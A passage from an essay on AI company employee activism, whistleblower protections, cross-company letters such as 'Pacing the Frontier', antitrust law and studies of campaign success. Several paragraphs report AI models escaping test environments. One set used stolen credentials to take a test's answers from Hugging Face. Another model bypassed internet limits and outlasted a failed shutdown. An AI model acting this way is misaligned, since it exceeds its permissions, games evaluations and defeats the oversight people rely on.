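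Korbak said that nobody had put the reason in writing. All three denied leaking to *The Information*, which had reported in September that a technique used in OpenAI's Astra model might make it harder to monitor. Researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to preserving this ability, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article had undermined that effort.

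OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI also said, without giving specifics, that each researcher had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond the work with METR, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

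Later that month, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research organisation Redwood Research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this from press reports and a letter to Altman by twenty Democratic members of Congress. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide misconduct. The setting may have erased evidence that would have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI right.

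OpenAI had some reason to be nervous about leaks. Free Press Journal reports that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, though nothing connects the three researchers to that case.

### The worry about outside auditors

In their letter, the researchers mainly asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and to protect open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also wanted written rules for such contacts, so that everyone would know what was allowed.

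They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or limit what METR could see. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that METR and Redwood had been given only six days for the Hugging Face investigation. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.

OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations, and in November it named METR as one of its outside assessors. The researchers' worst fears therefore did not come true. Their letter may have helped, but Altman had already made his promise, and breaking it during a public dispute would have been embarrassing.

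Even with formal access, METR's auditors can ask only for documents they know about, and they depend on employees to tell them what else to ask for. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders may answer the auditors' questions without volunteering anything more.

It is still unclear what the three shared, with whom, and which rules they broke. The members of Congress sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions covering these points and asked for answers by 13 November. No reply appears to be public. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. If it had previously tolerated that conduct, its explanation would look like a pretext.

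OpenAI has faced a similar accusation before. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. According to *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, he said the company objected to his sharing a safety document with outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising security concerns with the board.

### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws forbid punishing workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has special rules for AI companies. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but Senator Chuck Grassley proposed one, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

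| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Employees, and also contractors in a June 2026 version |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act that has happened or very probably will | A breach of federal law on AI, a security weakness, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
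| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate | The company, national authorities or EU bodies, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, court orders against retaliation, and legal fees for employees who win | Compensation and temporary court orders, with the employer having to justify the punishment | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

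SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out most of a company's staff. An engineer who builds a model's training software, for instance, might notice a danger but not be covered, because assessing it isn't part of their job. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late changes to the bill narrowed who was eligible. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports to the government or inside the company, but only if they concern suspected violations of the law.

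The danger also has to be a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face did not cause harm on that scale, though an employee might reasonably have feared that a similar failure could.

Months before that attack, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the members of Congress, who cited the *New York Times*. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees. SB 53 would have protected them from punishment only if managing such risks was part of their jobs and they reasonably believed that they were reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

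The second route is easier than it sounds, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who shows that the company is ignoring its framework is therefore reporting a breach of state law. This makes the framework's wording more important, since employees can report a broken promise to test every model before staff use it but have very little to report if the company calls that testing an aspirational goal.

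SB 53 also helps employees prove retaliation, which companies rarely admit to. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies having done. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone in her position can prove retaliation, and that other employees notice this.

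SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and to send them monthly updates on any investigation. This made part of the second "Right to Warn" request a legal duty.

EU law protects more people, but normally only if they report a breach of the law rather than a danger alone. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting one can itself be a breach. A worker may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually three months, or if the danger is imminent. These rules don't cover DeepMind's London staff, but British law protects reports of dangers to health or safety as well as breaches of the law, though workers must meet stricter conditions if they go to the press.

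The proposed federal act would make it easier for staff in the United States to qualify for whistleblower protection, because the danger they report would not have to be catastrophic or illegal. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The proposal had not become law by late August.

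### Reporting a danger and opposing a policy

Neither SB 53 nor the federal proposal would clearly have protected the three OpenAI researchers, even if their account is right. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A company can't easily protect its secrets if each employee can choose an organisation to share them with. But METR understands these systems better than most state officials do, so the law discourages employees from taking their concerns to some of the people best able to judge whether those concerns are justified.

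A more basic problem for coalitions is that whistleblower law mainly protects information given to managers or the authorities. But a coalition grows when employees tell colleagues who have no power to investigate, and its members often want the company to stop doing something legal.

Military contracts are the clearest example, because an engineer who objects to terms permitting "any lawful use" is objecting to uses the law allows. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

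The same employee could therefore have strong protection for one action and almost none for another. The table gives the likely position in California, though a court would look closely at the facts.

| What the employee does | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| A safety tester warns the attorney general that a model could help someone carry out a mass killing | Strong, under SB 53 |
| An engineer tells a manager that the company is breaking the law | Good, under the general whistleblower law |
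| A researcher sends confidential test results to an outside evaluator without permission | Probably none |
| Staff sign a petition against a lawful military contract | None as whistleblowers, and uncertain under labour law |
| Staff occupy an executive's office | Very little |
| A researcher donates to a super PAC that the company's president opposes | Good, because state law forbids employers to control their employees' politics |

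A coalition can reduce the risk by keeping reports of a breach separate from its petitions. Members who have evidence of a breach can report it to the attorney general, preferably after seeing a lawyer, while the petition uses only public information. The petition will be weaker without the confidential facts, but the company will find it harder to present a policy dispute as a breach of confidentiality.

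## Alliances across companies and with outsiders

Employees who leave company secrets out of a petition can invite staff at other companies to sign it. They have good reason to do so, because executives often respond to demands for restraint by saying that a competitor would take the contract or release the model anyway.

### Why one company's staff may not be enough

The executives' argument has the form of a prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to hold back, for example by refusing a contract or delaying a model. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's value first.

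| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by going ahead too and 0 by holding back. So A goes ahead whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each company ends up with 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by holding back.

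If A's staff can reduce the company's payoff from going ahead by 2, by resigning or refusing the work, A does better by holding back, whatever B does. But B still goes ahead and gets 4, while A gets nothing, so A's executives have a strong reason to break up the coalition before it can act. If staff at both companies can do the same, both companies hold back and get 3 each, a result their executives wanted but could not reach on their own.

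This arrangement only works if the executives would like everyone to hold back, and an executive who thinks the army should have the technology would not. It can also fail if the staff of a third company don't join.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of those two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*).

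Outsiders organised the letter, so neither Google nor OpenAI could fire them for it. The organisers told signers that they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, and they checked that every signer worked at one of the two companies, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. About half the signers kept their names private.

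By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 Google employees and more than 40 OpenAI employees had signed the open letter. A day later it had more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported almost a thousand.

On 27 February Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. This seemed to be what the letter's signers wanted, though nobody has shown that the letter prompted it. OpenAI then signed its own Pentagon deal and tied its limit on autonomous weapons to existing law. Google signed a deal two months later without binding limits. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before the letter appeared, so the Pentagon already had another supplier.

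Employees learned from the letter where their counterparts stood, but Google's executives still didn't know what OpenAI's executives would do, and the signers had not threatened either company with consequences for going ahead. The chief executives were not inclined to cooperate. Fortune reports that Amodei called OpenAI's approach to its deal "safety theater", and that Altman then said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Employees were more willing to cooperate, and some from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the March amicus brief supporting Anthropic.

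### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, staff at competing companies published another joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", this time signed by many of their executives as well. It appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to take the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face had detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

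The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work. Such tools would presumably include ways to check that a competitor or another country had slowed down. The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet.

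The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

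The most senior signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

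Careful wording helped attract so many people. thezvi points out that people could sign without believing a slowdown was needed now or holding any particular view of how bad the danger was. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone, objected to that vagueness. He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look foolish for announcing that it "could help create dramatically better commutes".

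### When the chief executive signs too

Staff petitions normally ask management to give something up, but "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government for help, and the management of two companies agreed with it. Signing was therefore fairly safe, especially at Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was near the top of the list. Fewer than a quarter of the signers stayed anonymous, compared with about half in February. The number of signers is weak evidence of how many would oppose their own executives.

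Critics accused the companies of wanting rules that would suit them, and of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop on their own. The AI Daily Brief found merit in these complaints in *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he had signed the statement because he agreed with it, and that he believed every signer he knew was sincere. Google's Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis were not among the prominent signers.

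Even if everyone was sincere, the letter was more a joint request from staff and executives for a way out of the prisoner's dilemma than pressure from below, as one would expect if executives want restraint but can't trust their competitors. It may still have been useful to staff afterwards, because in endorsing it OpenAI accepted that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Employees can quote that if the company later resists.

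Some signers were also less comfortable with their employers than the executives who signed. Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori both signed and had resigned by the end of October. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, also signed.

### Pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies slowed some of their work over the following months without waiting for an international agreement.

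| When in 2026 | What the company did | Reason it gave | Documented staff role |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold | The attack on Hugging Face | Researchers were worried, but there is no known joint demand |
| September | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | A model had escaped from a restricted environment | None known |
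| 28 September | OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was too prone to unauthorised behaviour | Researchers raised the concerns |
| November | Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind the decision | Staff were debating whether to train new models, but there is no known joint demand |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the attack on Hugging Face had caught OpenAI officials unaware and that the company was overhauling its research and training systems. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that it moved resources towards safety. Smaller training runs continued (Fortune, 2026). A week before the announcement, a source told Axios that researchers inside the companies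 had "a lot of real concern" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). An embarrassing attack on another company would probably have led to a pause even if researchers had not been concerned.

In the second week of September, Altman told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might slow down further, perhaps together with other companies, though he expected some to refuse (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, citing Bloomberg). A Chinese account of the same Bloomberg report, 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI考虑放缓尖端AI开发 奥特曼希望其他公司也能跟进* (2026), adds that employees of the leading companies had been voicing their fears in public for weeks, which made people inside more anxious.

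Coxon resigned from Anthropic that week, but Altman had said in July that he was already talking to White House officials about the need for a slowdown. Pachocki is a more likely influence than Coxon. Shortly before the meeting, he published an essay arguing that companies should coordinate a slowdown when necessary, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until companies had common safety standards. As chief scientist, he is close to the ideal senior sponsor, but he may have been expressing his own view rather than passing on a staff demand.

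Politicians were pressing for much the same thing. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

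Staff played their clearest role in the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) writes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held the model back because of concerns its researchers had voiced. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Jain had also signed the July letter. But it is her job to say when a model isn't ready, so this was a safety team doing its work rather than a coalition forcing a concession. OpenAI also had another reason to look careful, because AI executives were due at the White House the day after it announced the delay.

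By November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, some of whom thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

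Six days after that article, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote that no security incident prompted the decision. The article can't have caused the delay, because an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned the delay to Mills. The internal debate might have contributed, but Anthropic hasn't said so. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks before the announcement, so it had public investors who might dislike a delay.

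Anthropic's decision to pause pretraining for six weeks weakens the claim that no company can hold back alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic judged that it could accept the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the pause was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

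Amodei thinks careful practices can spread without any agreement, partly through recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this story and gives no figures. But staff can use this method to put pressure on a company they have never worked for without signing anything.

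### Staff protest and newspaper reporting at Microsoft

Inside and outside pressure are easier to tell apart in a 2025 case at Microsoft. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, had campaigned since 2024 for the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.) In April 2025 two employees disrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations and lost their jobs. In May Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

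On 6 August the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft ordered a new review by an outside law firm. Protesters then set up a camp at its headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four employees over these protests. On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report and had therefore cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

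The order of events suggests that the newspaper's reporting influenced Microsoft more than the protests did. More than a year of protest had not led Microsoft to cut off these services, and it ordered the new review before the camp and the sit-in. Smith also credited the *Guardian*, whose reporters had information that Microsoft could not get because it doesn't read its customers' data. The protesters had raised a broad moral objection, but the article gave evidence that one customer was breaking Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft could then act against one unit and keep its other Israeli contracts, which was far less than the protesters wanted.

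But the journalists had used leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed people who worked there, so some employees probably did more by talking to reporters than their colleagues did by protesting. The protests may also have kept attention on the subject inside the company and made a second denial harder to maintain. Google staff held sit-ins over Project Nimbus in 2024, but there was no comparable disclosure about a particular customer, and the contract continued.

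### What competition law allows

A company can delay its own product, but competitors who agree to delay theirs may break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

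Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", said antitrust was one of the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* raised the same problem about Altman's September remarks.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. To win, the subscribers would have to show that the companies had made an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that such a case cannot proceed on similar behaviour by competitors unless other facts point to an agreement. OpenAI's pauses followed its own security failures, and Anthropic chose its delay two months after the suit, so these look like separate decisions. Altman's talk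 of coordinating with other companies would be stronger evidence for the subscribers.

Even a weak lawsuit can make executives cautious about talking to competitors, and it gives them a respectable reason to refuse when staff ask for such talks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Companies have much more freedom to lobby together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. This protection covers the July letter because its signers addressed the federal government, but it might not cover a letter in which the same executives promised each other to slow down.

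Employees have their own exemption from antitrust law. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour "is not a commodity", and workers who strike together do not usually break antitrust law, even though they are jointly withholding labour their employers want to buy. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that a union keeps this protection as long as it acts in its own interest and does not combine with groups outside the labour movement. In 1945 the Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to shut out their competitors.

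The exemption is less certain to cover a strike over the speed of AI development, because it is meant for disputes about work. The closest precedent concerns dockworkers who refused to load goods for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that the legal limits on court orders against strikes still applied despite the dockworkers' political motive. But in another case that year, it ruled that the same boycott broke labour law because it harmed companies that had no part in the dispute. Most of these cases involve unions, and a court might treat an informal group of researchers differently.

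A joint pledge by researchers to stop work, like the conditional one proposed on LessWrong, would be legally safest if only ordinary employees organised and signed it. Executives' signatures made "Pacing the Frontier" more impressive, but on a pledge to stop work they could lead a court to conclude that the companies themselves had made the agreement.

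## What research says about success, and whether staff should have this power

A list of well-known campaigns can't show how often staff win, or why, so several researchers have gathered larger sets of cases and looked for patterns. Most of these sets cover the whole technology industry, because frontier AI companies have had too few campaigns to compare.

### What the studies found

Belfield examined whether AI activism between 2013 and 2019 met the conditions that earlier researchers had linked to success. Experts tend to persuade people in power when an issue is new and uncertain and the experts agree with each other. Workers tend to win when their employer can't easily replace them or do without them for long. AI researchers did well on both counts. In 2018, for example, a boycott by 50 of them soon led the South Korean university KAIST to state that it would not work on autonomous weapons.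 People in AI were also willing to leave their jobs. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 per cent of them had left a company over work they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all tech workers.

These conditions can't be the whole explanation, because some campaigns failed in the same years and the same job market. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) lists several. Microsoft bid for the JEDI military contract even though employees asked it not to. About 6,000 Amazon employees asked the company to stop using AI to help extract oil, but it continued. Both companies would have given up far more by agreeing than Google did when it let Project Maven lapse.

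A larger collection suggests that timing mattered too. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) classified 150 actions over ethical issues from an online archive called Collective Action in Tech. Letters and petitions made up 73 of them, and only 11 were protest strikes. The archive contained no strike by a majority of a company's staff. In 2017 and 2018, campaigns sometimes won with the open support of just 1 to 3 per cent of employees, but companies then learned that they could wait out the bad press until a campaign faded.

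That would help explain why Google's later petitions did worse than the one over Maven. But Boag and colleagues classified actions by type and did not record whether each one succeeded, so the trend is their reading of prominent cases.

The same is true of a newer dataset. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, started with 11,859 newspaper articles and found 153 actions at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025, including lawsuits and individual resignations. Anonymous leaks and low-key internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 per cent of the actions. Pay, benefits and employment status prompted about twice as many actions as war and the Palestinian cause combined. Actions peaked in the late 2010s. Abdalla believes successes have also become rarer, partly because companies now punish activists more often and sign contracts with clauses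 that stop them from cancelling under staff pressure.

The closest thing to a test of what gets results is *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024), which compared 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which an AI system harmed people working for the employer or platform that used it. An incident counted as fixed if the company repaired the system, stopped using it or paid compensation. Workers with recognised expertise or a strong position in the job market were more likely to get a fix, while those with neither had to rely on courts or regulators.

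This supports the view that scarce skills give staff bargaining power. It doesn't show that the same skills would help an engineer who objects to how a customer uses a model, since a company can often fix a payroll algorithm without losing revenue.

A campaign that fails may still lead to another. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that activism over social issues at a technology company made activism over pay and conditions more likely six months to a year later. They argue that the first campaign builds solidarity among participants and brings them into conflict with management. The union drive at Google DeepMind, which grew out of anger over military work, fits this pattern. But the study measured further activism, not whether companies made concessions, and unpopular managers might well cause both kinds of protest without one leading to the other.

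Success at one company can also spread. In their research review, *Social Activism in and Around Organizations* (2016), Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta concluded that activists who want widespread change often gain more from their effect on other organisations than on the one they target. Facial recognition is a likely example from the AI industry. In June 2020 IBM announced that it would no longer sell the technology to the police. Amazon and Microsoft soon restricted their own sales, and Microsoft's president acknowledged the other two companies' decisions.

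### Why nobody knows the success rate

Any measured success rate depends heavily on which attempts the researcher counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees across the industry try 100 times in a year to change a company policy. Sixty of these attempts are private, and 30 of them succeed. The other 40 are public campaigns, and 8 of them succeed. Newspapers report all 8 successful campaigns but only 16 of the 32 that fail.

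| What the researcher counts | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt, private or public | 38 | 100 | 38% |
| All public campaigns | 8 | 40 | 20% |
| Campaigns that newspapers reported | 8 | 24 | 33% |
| The same 24, counting only gains that last five years | 4 | 24 | 17% |
| The same 24, counting only gains that the company credits to staff | 2 | 24 | 8% |

Private attempts are probably the largest gap in the real data. People who work at AI companies told Cihon and colleagues that employees often raise ethical concerns in project meetings, but hardly anyone documents these concerns. If a manager agrees and changes the design, neither side has much reason to tell a journalist.

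Failures disappear from the record more easily than successes, particularly when the workers aren't well known. An analysis from FASPE, an organisation that teaches professional ethics, counted comments about tech workers' protests on the forum Hacker News. It found far more comments on protests at the largest companies and far fewer on protests by people in insecure jobs. News archives have similar gaps. Abdalla's list and the Collective Action in Tech archive share only about 40 per cent of their actions, though partly because the archive leaves out people who acted alone.

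Even the number of protests is uncertain. Anway's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* reports, based on the archive's data, that American tech workers took one action in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021. Activism surely grew, but the archive's founders began collecting cases late in that period, so they were more likely to hear about recent ones.

Companies also have good reason not to credit their staff, because that would encourage the next campaign. When Google left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, it cited a lack of resources.

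Whether a campaign counts as a success can also depend on when it is judged. In 2018 hundreds of Amazon employees demanded in a letter that the company stop selling facial recognition to the police. Cihon and colleagues list the letter among the failures, because Amazon kept selling. Boag and colleagues include it in one of their three successful campaigns, because Amazon suspended the sales in 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, and extended the ban indefinitely in 2021. Google's promise not to build weapons counted as a success for almost seven years, until Google withdrew it.

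A better study would start from staff demands instead of news stories. Researchers could ask current and former staff at a few companies to list every demand they remember making, including private ones, and check whether the company had met each one after one year and after five. Staff would still forget some failed demands, but this method would miss fewer of them than news coverage does.

### The case for staff influence

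The evidence on how often staff win is poor, but the argument over whether they should win is fairly clear. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) examined 25 collective actions over AI between 2010 and 2020, ten of them against specific contracts. It found that workers gave three reasons why they should have a say: the system harmed them personally, they had built it and should have some control over its use, or they understood it better than other people did.

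The argument from knowledge is especially strong for researchers at frontier companies, because they see a model months before the public does and know which tests the company skipped. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two of the company's employees warned executives about poor monitoring of new models, a warning no regulator was in a position to give.

A simpler argument for staff power is that staff built the system. An engineer who declines to work on a weapon is deciding how to use their own labour, and no one has to be elected to do that. The same is true of each engineer when several refuse together.

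Supporters also argue that staff often act where no law applies. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) describes American AI regulation as "fragmented and reactive". If no law covers whether a model is safe to release, the company's executives decide, and the public didn't elect them either. The realistic choice is then whether those executives face pressure from their staff or mainly from investors and customers.

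Some would make this influence formal. Ferreras (2025), in *Corporate Governance for Ethical AI Development*, argues that protecting whistleblowers is not enough, and that AI workers need a real voice in company decisions. Ferreras calls them "labor investors" because they invest their work in a company as shareholders invest money. Ferreras's earlier book, *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), proposed giving a company two chambers, one elected by shareholders and one by workers, with major decisions requiring a majority in each. Unlike the organisers of a petition, staff representatives would then have a mandate.

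### The case against it

Without such elections, a coalition speaks only for the people who join it. If 2 per cent of employees force a company to drop a project, the other 98 per cent may disagree or not care. Even a unanimous staff would be a poor sample of the public. AI researchers are much richer than most people, and Abdalla notes that American tech workers lean towards the Democratic Party. Many employees also own shares whose value depends on the decisions they are trying to influence.

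The most effective methods may also be the least democratic. Alex Turner's plan to stop Google's Pentagon contract, for example, depended on one executive. It was a sensible strategy, but it would have given one person's conscience more weight than the views of thousands of colleagues. The findings in *No Simple Fix* suggest that companies respond most to workers who are already in a strong position. The Roosevelt Institute is mainly concerned about people whom AI manages, monitors or replaces, and the researchers who build those systems have no particular claim to speak for them.

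Military work raises a harder objection. In an appendix to his paper, Belfield describes AI researchers as a "veto player", someone whose agreement is needed for any change. On this view, AI companies can take up military work on a large scale only if the government, managers and staff all agree. Belfield describes this power without criticizing it, but a critic could object that citizens can vote out a government that misuses its army, but not a group of engineers who leave the army without a technology that the legislature has paid for.

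Supporters usually reply that one company's staff can't really veto anything, since the government can go to another supplier, as it did when Palantir took over Google's work on Maven. This reply is fair for a single company, but it gets weaker as alliances between companies get stronger. Staff who organised every capable supplier would have the veto that critics fear.

The "Never Again" pledge of December 2016 came closer to that than most campaigns. Donald Trump had said during his campaign that he would "certainly implement" a database of Muslims in the United States. After he won, 2,843 tech workers promised not to help build databases that target people by religion or national origin, and ten large companies, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, made similar commitments. The new administration never pursued the registry. Boag and colleagues count this as a success, though nobody has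 shown that the industry's refusal was the reason.

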